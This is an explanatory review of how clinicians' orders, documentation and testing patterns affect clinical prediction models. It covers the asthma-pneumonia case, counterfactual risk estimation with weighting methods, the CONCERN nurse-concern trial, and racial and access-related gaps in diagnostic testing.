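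Two features of the design limit what the AUROC shows about early warning. The team excluded children who met the sepsis criteria within the four hours, but not children whom doctors already suspected of having an infection. Four hours is also long enough for a doctor to examine and treat a child, so the model could predict organ failure before it happens but after the doctor suspects an infection. Testing the model separately on children with no culture or antibiotic order by the end of the four hours would show how much this matters.

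The study also excluded children who died in the emergency department or were transferred to a hospital outside the registry. Albu and colleagues advise against exclusions that depend on events after the prediction, because in live use no one can yet tell which patients to leave out. The PECARN team may have had little choice about excluding the transferred children, because it could not follow their outcomes.

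In the Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026), Alpern says the aim is to make staff reconsider a child who might otherwise seem low-risk. The AUROC among children whom triage nurses rated less urgent would therefore be more informative than the overall AUROC, which includes many easy comparisons between very sick children and children with minor complaints.

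### How much accuracy the restriction costs

Studies that remove clinicians' decisions from a model usually report small losses, but they remove different things.

| Study | Inputs removed | AUROC with them | AUROC without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preserving Informative Presence* | A yes-or-no flag for laboratory orders | 0.849 | 0.831 |
| Recovery after cardiac arrest | Heart procedures and tests of nerve and brain activity | 0.983 | 0.979 |
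| Sepsis | Severity scores related to the diagnosis | 0.984 | 0.963 |
| Shock | Severity scores and the variables that define shock | 0.985 | 0.734 |

The first comparison most clearly isolates the effect of adding information on whether staff had ordered tests. Both models used age and five vital signs, and neither used laboratory values, so the difference of 0.018 comes from this information. Adding it reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs by about a tenth.

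The cardiac arrest figures come from *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome*, which covered 414 patients. Removing four of the 91 inputs barely changed the result, but the remaining 87 included neurological examinations and many blood results. When inputs overlap this much, a model that loses one group can recover most of the same information from another. For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn against using a single removal test to measure how much clinicians' judgment contributed.

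In the last two rows, from *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, the researchers removed inputs that helped define the diagnosis. The shock model's drop to 0.734 suggests that it had mostly been repeating the diagnostic rule. That is a different problem from relying on test orders, so a developer can't use the drop to estimate how much performance a sepsis model would lose without them.

### Why past data overstate the loss

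All of these losses were measured on records in which clinicians had already acted on many of the patients. If the model is meant to warn clinicians before they act, their orders would not exist yet when it runs, so the unrestricted model would not have them either.

In the hypothetical hospital from the earlier example, doctors working without alerts order lactate for 80 of 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of 900 others. Sixty of the septic patients and 180 of the others have a fast pulse, both before and after the orders. Within each group, doctors order lactate equally often for patients with and without a fast pulse. One model uses the pulse and the order, and the other uses only the pulse.

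| | Pulse and order | Pulse only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on complete records | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AUROC before any order | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Estimated risk for a fast pulse, before any order | 7% | 25% |
| Actual risk for those patients | 25% | 25% |

On complete records, restricting the inputs appears to lower ranking performance by 0.20. Before any order exists, the restricted model ranks patients no worse than the unrestricted one, and its risk estimates are much better. The unrestricted model predicts a lower risk when the order is missing. With a cutoff of 10%, it would flag nobody, while the restricted model would flag 240 patients, including 60 with sepsis.

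Real patients may be harder to identify early, because their pulse may not have risen yet. Kamran's comparison model, which used no orders, did only slightly better than chance before the first order. Restricting the inputs prevents a model from depending on orders, but it can't add a physiological signal that the data lack. Developers therefore have to compare the models with and without orders on the same patients, at the intended time of use.

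### Labels that still depend on clinicians

Even a model that uses only routine measurements can learn doctors' habits from the outcome label. Suppose 1,000 patients have a fever and 1,000 do not, and 100 in each group have sepsis. Doctors recognize and treat 90 of the septic patients with a fever but only 50 of those without one. If the label counts sepsis only when it was treated, a model whose sole input is temperature will estimate the risk at 9% with a fever and 5% without. The true risk is 10% in both groups, so the model underestimates risk more for the group in which doctors miss more sepsis.

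The PECARN label has this weakness. It requires suspected infection plus either death or at least two points on the Phoenix score, which measures organ dysfunction. Researchers must infer suspicion from the record. *Association of the child opportunity index with in-hospital mortality*, a study of children in intensive care, inferred it from antibiotics given in the first 24 hours. The points can also depend on which tests doctors order. In *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children*, more than 85% of the children had missing data on blood clotting, which is part of the score. If researchers count a missing test as normal, a child with an undetected clotting problem gets no points for it.

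A treatment withheld from a model's inputs can still affect its labels. *CardioMeta* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether people have diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. Its diabetes prediction excludes diabetes drugs and blood sugar from the inputs, but people taking diabetes drugs are still labeled as having diabetes. People with undiagnosed diabetes are labeled as having it only if a blood test reveals it. The model's three predictions also share one internal representation of the patient, so the exclusions work only if the withheld inputs are kept out of that representation too.

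Restricting a model's inputs to data from before clinicians act can't stop it from learning doctors' habits if it is trained to predict their treatment decisions. *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning* describes models that predict whether a child will receive antibiotics or resuscitation. These decisions are convenient targets because they are more common than organ failure and easier to assign a time to.

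## Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A history of asthma exists before any clinician acts, so it would qualify as a pre-intervention feature, but it still led to misleading predictions in a well-known medical model. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one of these models learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

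The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk. In the talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, so hospital treatment may not explain the whole difference.

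The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers rejected the networks because, although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they could not see what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same rule, because they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

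Caruana's team later built a more accurate model with data on 14,199 of the patients, training it on 9,847 and testing on the rest. The model graphs the effect of each input in a form that a doctor can read and edit. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspects that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

### Observed risk and risk without treatment

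Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 9,000 without. It sends 90% of the asthma patients to intensive care. Of those, 5% die, compared with 20% of the asthma patients who don't go. The observed risk for asthma patients is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

If 12% of the other patients die, asthma appears to cut the risk of death nearly in half.

P(Y | X) is the probability of outcome Y for patients with characteristics X under the care they actually received. P(Yᵃ | X) is the probability if all of them received treatment a, where a is 1 for intensive care and 0 for none. If the treated and untreated asthma patients are otherwise alike, P(Y | X) is 6.5%, P(Y¹ | X) is 5% and P(Y⁰ | X) is 20%. Estimating P(Yᵃ | X) is called prediction under intervention, or counterfactual prediction.

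A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthma patient needs to compare the 20% with the 5%. The 6.5% is useful for other purposes. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

Removing treatment from the inputs doesn't raise the predicted risk from 6.5% to 20%. None of the 46 inputs to the 2015 model recorded intensive care, but the model still learned its effect, because the treatment had changed who died. Removing asthma as well would not be enough. With no other inputs, the model would give everyone the average risk, (65 + 1,080) / 10,000, or about 11.5%, still far below 20%. With other inputs, it could partly infer asthma from wheezing. An expert can raise the asthma weight by hand, but has to know by how much.

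*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the asthma case as a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the risk the developers wanted to know. It points out that such mismatches often arise because doctors do their jobs well. More accurate records would therefore not remove them.

### Four ways to handle later treatment

Many models predict risk over several years, during which patients may start treatment at any time. Developers have to decide how the model should handle those patients. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) sets out four options and applies them to data from 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. The table shows the estimates for a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis. T is the time of death, V is the time of transplant,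 and t is ten years.

| Option | Risk being estimated | Notation, given X | Ten-year estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with or without a transplant | P(T ≤ t) | 43% |
| Composite outcome | Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | P(min(T, V) ≤ t) | 95% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | P(T ≤ t and T < V) | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received a transplant | P(T⁰ ≤ t) | 59–62% |

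All four estimates can be correct because they answer different questions. A patient who asks about her prospects with the current waiting list needs the 43%, and one who asks whether she will die waiting needs the 34%. Planners can use the composite outcome to estimate how many patients will still be on dialysis. These three estimates hold only if doctors keep treating similar patients about as often as they did in the data. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore conclude that only the hypothetical risk can inform a decision about starting the treatment.

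Developers often stop following patients once they are treated, which can produce either of the last two estimates. Suppose 40 of 100 patients receive a transplant on the first day and 30 of the other 60 die. If the developers count the 40 as patients who did not die untreated, the risk is 30%. If they treat the outcomes of the 40 as unknown, standard survival methods give 30/60, or 50%. The second figure is a valid estimate of the hypothetical risk only if the 40 would have died at the same rate as the other 60 had they not received transplants. They would not have if surgeons had chosen healthier patients for transplant.

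Published models often leave the choice unclear. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. In five, follow-up stopped at transplant, with no explanation of how this affected the meaning of the risk. Another five were published with no account of how transplants were handled.

### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

In the pneumonia example, 20 of the 100 untreated asthma patients died. The untreated risk for asthma patients is 20% only if those 100 were typical. If doctors mostly kept the milder cases out of intensive care, 20% would be too low.

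| | Severe pneumonia | Mild pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients | 500 | 500 |
| Not sent to intensive care | 20 | 80 |
| Deaths among those not sent | 8 (40%) | 12 (15%) |
| Weight for each patient not sent | 500/20 = 25 | 500/80 = 6.25 |
| Deaths after weighting | 200 | 75 |

Inverse probability weighting corrects for the doctors' selection. Each patient gets a weight of

1 / P(A = a | X)

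where A is the treatment the patient received and X now includes severity. Only 4% of the severe cases went untreated, so each of them counts as 25 patients. The weighted group again has 500 severe and 500 mild cases, and 275 of the 1,000 die. The untreated risk is therefore 27.5%. The unweighted figure of 20% was too low because four out of five untreated patients had mild pneumonia.

Developers can build a prediction model by fitting an ordinary regression to the untreated patients, using these weights. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) shows that the finished model can use fewer inputs than the weights do. This is useful when a record contains clinician-derived signals. For example, a test order placed before treatment may help explain why a doctor treated one patient and not another, so developers could use it to calculate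 the weights but leave it out of the model. Developers need some medical knowledge to choose the variables for the weights, because adjusting for the wrong ones can introduce bias.

### Treatment that starts after the prediction

*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2017) considers patients who start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. Its example is QRISK3, which predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. QRISK3's developers excluded people who were already taking statins, which lower cholesterol, but kept those who started later. A person's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people soon began taking statins, and a doctor might then withhold statins because the predicted risk is low.

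Two simple corrections don't work. Excluding everyone who later started statins leaves a healthier group than average, since people whose cholesterol rose were more likely to start them. Adding later cholesterol readings as an input hides part of the benefit of statins, and nobody knows those readings when the prediction is made.

A marginal structural model solves this by weighting patients at each visit. The weight is the product, over all visits, of

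P(treatment received | earlier treatment, first measurements) / P(treatment received | earlier treatment, all measurements so far)

For example, a woman might stay off statins at two visits. At the first visit, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1. By the second, her cholesterol has risen. People with her first measurements had a 70% chance of remaining untreated at that visit, but those whose cholesterol had also risen had only a 35% chance. Her weight is 1 × 0.70/0.35 = 2, so she counts as both herself and a similar woman who started statins. The developers then fit a weighted regression on the first measurements and the treatment at each visit. To predict a new patient's untreated risk, they set treatment to "none" at every visit.

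Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two visits. They counted how many patients would start treatment under a rule that required an untreated risk above 40%. In one version of the simulation, 2.9% of patients would start treatment based on a model that ignored treatment, 14.9% based on a model trained only on people untreated at the start, and 29.2% based on the marginal structural model. The researchers gave the marginal structural model every variable that had influenced treatment, so these results show how it performs under ideal conditions.

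Another approach is to take the effect of treatment from randomized trials. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this pragmatic and promising. If trials had shown that intensive care cuts the risk of death by three quarters, the first version of the asthma example would give

untreated risk = 6.5% / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 20%

This requires the effect to be the same in the hospital's patients as in the trials, which often enroll a narrower group.

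### Assumptions that hospital data can violate

Weighting depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the data include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the hospital in the asthma example had not recorded severity, the analysts would have estimated an untreated risk of 20% instead of 27.5%, and they could not have detected the error from their data. Such gaps are likely because much of what doctors notice at the bedside goes unrecorded. Sperrin and colleagues add that staff measure sicker patients more often, so healthier patients have fewer of the measurements needed for the weights.

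In the dialysis study, four methods of estimating the same hypothetical risk gave results between 59% and 62%, but their agreement is little reassurance that the estimates are right. All four used age and type of dialysis, and two also used body mass index, blood calcium and a score for other illnesses. If something else influenced who received a transplant, all four could be wrong in the same direction.

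The second assumption, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. If doctors had sent all 500 severe asthma patients to intensive care, the weight would be 500/0, and no calculation could estimate their untreated risk. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable. When 20 severe patients represent 500, one more death among the 20 would raise the estimate from 27.5% to 30%.

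Boyer and colleagues warn that violations may be common because researchers often assemble prediction datasets without considering who was eligible for treatment. The real asthma patients may be an example. If nearly all of them went to intensive care, the records contain few patients from whom to estimate the risk without it. Caruana's team is probably right that they would have been in much greater danger at home, but such records may not be enough to estimate how much greater. Withholding care to find out would be unethical, as Caruana notes.

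The third assumption, consistency, requires a well-defined treatment. "Intensive care" may mean a ventilator for one patient and a night of close observation for another, and a recorded statin prescription doesn't show whether the patient took the pills. Boyer and colleagues consider such hidden versions of a treatment particularly likely in health records. The assumption also fails if treating one patient affects another, for example by taking the last intensive care bed.

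### Checking predictions against outcomes nobody observed

A model may predict that an asthma patient has a 27.5% risk without intensive care, but if she goes to intensive care, nobody will learn what would have happened without it. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) cite a review of 13 studies of such predictions, none of which had assessed the model's performance.

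Comparing the predictions with the outcomes of patients who went untreated can be misleading. Suppose a model uses asthma but not severity as an input, and correctly predicts an average untreated risk of 27.5%. Only 20% of the untreated patients died, so the model would appear to overestimate risk. In simulations by Keogh and van Geloven, this comparison made a correct model look poorly calibrated and overstated its ability to rank untreated patients.

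Their own method creates a dataset in which everyone appears to have followed the same treatment plan:

1. Choose the plan, such as "never have a transplant".
2. Stop following each patient when his or her treatment departs from the plan.
3. Weight the remaining patients by the inverse of their chance of having followed the plan so far, given their measurements up to that point.
4. Calculate calibration, ranking and prediction error with those weights.

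They applied it to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The estimated AUROC was 0.781 for predictions without a transplant and 0.552 for predictions with one. The models could therefore help identify who was in most danger without a new liver, but were little use for predicting which recipients would do badly.

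This check relies on the same three assumptions as the model. When Keogh and van Geloven broke those assumptions in simulations, their estimates were biased but closer to the truth than the simple check's in 58 of 64 comparisons. An unrecorded factor could still distort both the predictions and this check of them.

Choosing a model by its performance on recorded outcomes can also select the wrong model. In a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, the average squared error on recorded outcomes was 2.9 for an ordinary model and 5.5 for a weighted one. With treatment withheld from everyone, the true error was 3.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the weighted one.

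The January 2025 version of their paper applies the method to real data on statins from 4,149 people in a US study of heart disease who had never taken statins and had no history of cardiovascular disease. The team fitted one ordinary model and one weighted to predict risk without statins, then evaluated both on half of the participants. They estimated performance without statins by modeling the outcome, by weighting, and by a "doubly robust" method that combines the two and requires only either the outcome model or the weighting model to be correct.

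| Evaluation | Error, ordinary model | Error, weighted model | AUROC, ordinary model | AUROC, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| No statins, outcome modeling | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| No statins, weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| No statins, doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The ordinary model was slightly better on recorded outcomes, but the weighted model was better in every estimate without statins. The ordinary model generally underestimated the risk without statins, as expected if some people in the data had benefited from them.

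The evidence is less firm than the consistent pattern suggests. Most of the differences between the models are small, and the standard error of each doubly robust AUROC is 0.023. The three methods should give similar estimates if their assumptions hold, but the estimates differ considerably, which Boyer and colleagues take as a sign that at least one of the underlying models is wrong. The paper also reports a lower AUROC without statins in its text but higher values in its table. The team knew only approximately when people started statins, so they picked a random month between examinations.

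*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) says that developers seldom use causal methods in prediction. It suggests, as one option, using ordinary models for purposes such as care planning rather than for treatment decisions. Yang and colleagues similarly ask developers to state when a model predicts risk under observed care, and to support any claim about the effect of acting on its predictions with a causal or comparative study.

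### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Treatment effects are sometimes visible in an ordinary model if its developers can plot predicted risk against each input. There is no biological reason for risk to change abruptly when a blood test reaches a round number, but doctors often use round numbers to decide whom to treat. Caruana warns that jumps at such values almost always come from human behavior or policy.

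Suppose the risk of death rises smoothly with a blood test result until the result reaches 50, then drops from 10% to 7%. If doctors treat 20% of patients just below 50 and 80% of those just above it, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the effect of treatment near that value is approximately

(10% − 7%) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 5 percentage points

The untreated risk there is about 11%, but the model never shows it. A doctor who saw only the drop might conclude that patients just above 50 need less care, when they are doing better because they received more care. The calculation applies only to patients near the cutoff and assumes that nothing else changes there.

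Treatment can also bend a risk curve in an implausible direction without causing a sharp jump. If doctors treat severe kidney failure much more aggressively than moderate kidney failure, patients with moderately raised creatinine may die more often than those with severely raised levels. A hospital that found this pattern could check whether it was treating the moderate group too late.

Unusual shapes in a risk curve can also come from how the data were recorded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the dataset used zero for rates that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Before attributing a jump in risk to treatment, developers need to check how the hospital recorded the measurement and whether treatment changed at that value.

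## Whether clinician behavior is a legitimate model input

Restricting a model's inputs and estimating risk under a stated treatment are both ways to remove or correct for the influence of clinicians' behavior. Some researchers instead consider that behavior among the most useful information in the record and deliberately build models on it. One such model, which uses documentation patterns that suggest nurses are worried about a patient, appeared to reduce deaths in a large randomized trial. There are three main objections to such inputs, and the evidence for each differs.

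### The case against

One objection is that signals from clinician behavior are redundant. If a tool meant to inform a doctor's judgment bases its score on her own orders, the score repeats what she already thinks and can't improve her decision. For this reason, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues want developers to show that a model adds to what doctors' actions already reveal.

Both premises have limits. A forecast of tomorrow's bed use doesn't have to inform anyone's judgment of a patient. A score reflects what its reader already thinks only if it comes from the reader's own behavior. A model can also combine clinicians' orders with other information. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model uses medications and procedures, yet it ranked patients accurately before the first order that suggested sepsis.

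Another objection is that the signals are unstable because they depend on local practice, which changes. The model's own alerts can change it. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from BEACON, a model that raises alarms for circulatory failure and partly uses how recently staff ordered laboratory tests as a sign of their concern. The frequency of lactate testing was 74% in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods.

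The alarms may therefore have produced some of the model's later inputs. But a patient's decline could also have prompted both the alarm and the test. The paper cites an earlier study in which Hyland and colleagues resampled their test data as if staff had measured everyone at even intervals. They found only a minor effect. Instability is a good reason to monitor a model, but the size of the instability has to be measured in each case.

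The last objection is that using clinician behavior as an input can be inequitable. If clinicians test some patients less, a model that treats a missing test as a sign of low risk will underestimate those patients' risk. The training labels can also miss illness in these patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) note in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* that developers often assume an untested patient would have had a normal result, and label that patient as not having the condition.

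### The case for

Supporters reply that the signals are real information about the patient. A nurse may notice that a patient is paler or slightly less alert than yesterday, or that his blood pressure takes longer to recover after she turns him. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, give these as examples of changes that vital signs may not capture. The nurse then checks him more often and writes more comments. If a developer removes that pattern from the inputs, the model may have no other information about what she saw.

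They also argue that knowledge about a patient is spread across a team. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a 2021 paper on the ideas behind CONCERN, says that other staff rarely view nurses' documentation. With paper charts, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a colored sheet at the front, but nothing in the electronic record stands out in the same way. *When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of nurses' intuition, cites research in which care was escalated late because nurses had not raised their concerns.

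A model that detects nurses' worry can be useful to a doctor who hasn't heard about it. Suppose 50 patients on a ward are deteriorating. Nurses are worried about 40 of them but have told the doctor about only 25. If the model detected every nurse's worry, the doctor would learn about 15 more patients. The model would be redundant for the nurses, and it would miss the 10 patients nobody was worried about.

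The third argument is that a model can be useful without detecting a risk before the clinician does. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that quantifying a risk the doctor already suspects is valuable. They also suggest using the doctor's behavior as a cross-check. Suppose one model infers from her actions after a lung scan that she considers the patient low-risk, while another model reads the scan itself and finds a high risk of a blood clot. Either the second model has misread the scan or the doctor has missed something, and somebody should look again. This use works only if the first model depends on what the doctor did.

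### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). The model's inputs include whether nurses take more measurements or write more notes than hospital policy requires, along with patterns such as the time of day and decisions about giving medication. Every hour it rates the patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red. The rating appears as an icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and they can open it to see the reasons.

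The developers trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. They defined deterioration as cardiac arrest, sepsis, a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or death. The average AUROC was about 0.95, but some of the outcomes the model predicts are staff decisions. Nurses often call the rapid response team because they are worried, so a model that detects their worry can predict their calls. A trial with death as an outcome is much better evidence of value to patients.

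Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to display the rating or continue usual care. The units were in four hospitals from two health systems in the northeastern United States. Each group had 37 units, including ordinary wards and intensive care units. The trial ran for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022 and included 60,893 hospital stays. It was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The table gives the results from the 2024 preprint. A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate with CONCERN.

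| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 of 33,024 (0.55%) | 265 of 27,869 (0.95%) | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | Rate ratio 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | Hazard ratio 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | Hazard ratio 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

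NEJM Journal Watch put the number needed to treat at 250, meaning one fewer death for every 250 patients whose care teams saw the rating. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The preprint says the stays were 11.2% shorter, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* repeats that figure, but the averages and the rate ratio both give 8.6%.

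More transfers and fewer deaths would make sense if the rating led doctors to move sick patients to intensive care sooner. But the table omits deaths that occurred after a transfer to intensive care, because the analysis counted only each patient's first event. The group with more transfers could therefore have had more uncounted deaths.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, about 314 patients in the CONCERN group would have died as a first event, 133 more than the 181 who did, and about 447 would have had a transfer first, 58 fewer than actually did. Even if all 58 extra transfer patients died afterward, they would account for less than half of the 133-death difference. This assumes that the other patients with sepsis or a transfer were equally likely to die in both groups. A count of all deaths would be more convincing.

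Another concern is that the analysis excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort care order before any of the trial's outcomes. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would be excluded from the CONCERN group, and its death rate would fall without anyone's care improving. Comparing how many patients were excluded from each group for this reason would show whether it mattered.

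Chance differences between units could also have affected the results. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, although the analysis adjusted for time in intensive care. Patients often moved between units in different groups. Rossetti and colleagues note that the pandemic disrupted the trial, and that nurses elsewhere, especially in other countries, may document differently.

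### What the trial means for the redundancy argument

If the benefit is real, it is strong evidence against the claim that a signal from clinicians' behavior can't help clinicians. The most likely explanation is that the icon drew a doctor's attention to a nurse's concern that the doctor didn't know about or hadn't acted on. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti described the aim as making nurses' expert instincts "visible to the entire care team."

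The trial did not test that explanation directly. That would require recording when each nurse became worried, when the doctor found out and what the doctor then did. A colored icon might also help by reminding nurses to act on their own concerns. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, says that the benefit of surveillance may depend on the whole process of detecting, communicating and responding to a problem, not just the algorithm's accuracy.

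The trial also doesn't show that CONCERN detects deterioration before anyone is concerned. The developers say it predicts deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning software systems, many of which rely on vital signs and laboratory results, but that isn't a lead over the nurse. If the nurse sees nothing wrong, the patient gets only the usual checks and would tend to have a green icon, which might falsely reassure a doctor.

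The trial also didn't compare CONCERN with a model that used only physiological measurements, so it can't show whether nurses' behavior is a better input than vital signs. It suggests only that displaying this rating was better than not displaying it.

Some evidence also suggests that the link between nurses' worry and their documentation can survive considerable disruption. The developers trained the model at one health system before the pandemic, and it appeared to help at both systems during the pandemic, despite staff shortages. Longer use could still weaken the link. Nurses might learn that extra notes turn the icon red and write them to get a doctor's attention, or a hospital might require more frequent checks for everyone.

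### How unequal testing is

The inequity argument assumes that clinicians test some groups of patients less than others who are equally ill. Chang and colleagues examined this in emergency departments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Michigan. They matched each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit by age, sex, main complaint and triage score. The table shows the share of visits with each test in Boston, where they had 94,320 matched visits.

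| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan results were similar. The gap in blood counts in Boston was 9.1 percentage points before matching, so most of it reflected differences in age, complaint and the other matching variables. Triage scores can be biased, but the results were similar when the team left them out of the matching.

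Chang and colleagues argue that even these small differences could have widespread effects, because many diagnoses depend on laboratory tests. Suppose serious infection is equally common in both groups, and a developer labels only infections found by a blood culture. If every culture is equally likely to find an infection, Black patients would have 92% as many recorded infections as White patients (9.5/10.3). For troponin, the bias would be in the opposite direction. The team did not measure the effect on any model, since that would require knowing which untested patients were ill.

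The direction of racial differences in testing also depends on the setting. Mupanomunda, Cosimi and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Use of Diagnostic Testing Vary by Race and Social Vulnerability*, counted tests at 85 hospitals in 2023. In 2.4 million emergency visits, White patients had more of every kind of test studied except a panel for covid-19, flu and RSV. Among 751,638 inpatient stays, Black patients had more of every kind except the test for *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. This conference abstract did not adjust for age or diagnosis, so illness could explain some of the differences.

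Fewer tests don't always mean missed illness. In *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) studied 3.7 million emergency encounters for complaints such as chest or abdominal pain. Black patients had lower odds of getting related tests, but the researchers suggest that doctors may be ordering more unnecessary tests for White patients.

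### Kidney disease in people whom doctors consider low-risk

Testing differs much more between patients whom doctors already consider high-risk and everyone else. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Early kidney disease has no symptoms, and doctors usually find it with a urine test.

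After accounting for other factors, the team found that people with diabetes had 10.4 times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period, and people with high blood pressure had 2.8 times. Women had lower odds than men (odds ratio 0.69). Non-White patients had higher odds than White patients (1.49), and people in the most deprived areas had slightly higher odds than others (1.11). The team suspects that the last two results reflect other illnesses it did not account for.

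To correct for unequal testing, the team treated each person's true disease stage as hidden:

1. In every six-month period, a person has no kidney disease, early disease or late disease, and can only stay the same or get worse.
2. The person may or may not have a test, with a probability that depends on the stage and on factors such as diabetes. A test reveals the true stage.
3. The model finds the rates of progression and testing that best fit the recorded tests and diagnoses.
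4. It then estimates who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the most closely watched group.
5. The team trains an ordinary prediction model on those estimated diagnoses.

People with no disease or early disease had, on average, about a 2.5% chance of being tested in a six-month period, compared with 58% for people with late disease. At 2.5%, someone with early disease would have about a 22% chance of being tested in five years. The team estimated that 58% of people with kidney disease had been diagnosed by the end of that time.

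The estimated number of diagnoses under closer testing was 1.55 times the number an ordinary model predicted for people without diabetes, and 1.13 times for people with diabetes. Removing ethnicity, sex and deprivation from the inputs left both ratios unchanged. The corrected model had a ratio of 1.01 in both groups, but this is weak evidence that the model was right, because the team scored it against diagnoses that the team had filled in using its own method.

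The simulations are a fairer test because the true answer is known. In them, the correction reduced the ratio for the under-tested group from 1.34 to 1.01. When the simulated tests sometimes missed the disease, it reduced the ratio only from 1.33 to 1.20, so how well the method works depends on its assumptions. The main finding is that when clinicians sensibly watch high-risk patients, other patients can look healthier than they are.

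### Patients who put off care

Some people have few tests because they rarely see a doctor. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared health records with surveys of 134,513 Americans, more than half of whom had delayed care or struggled to afford it. For 29 of 37 conditions, these patients' records were more likely than other patients' records to lack an illness the patient reported. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the condition was missing from the records of 47% of these patients and 41% of the others.

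The team also trained a model to predict new diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4% of cases among people with good access, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. AUROC did not differ significantly. Adding patient-reported illnesses raised sensitivity in the group with cost problems to 69.4%, so asking patients may be a practical way to fill some gaps.

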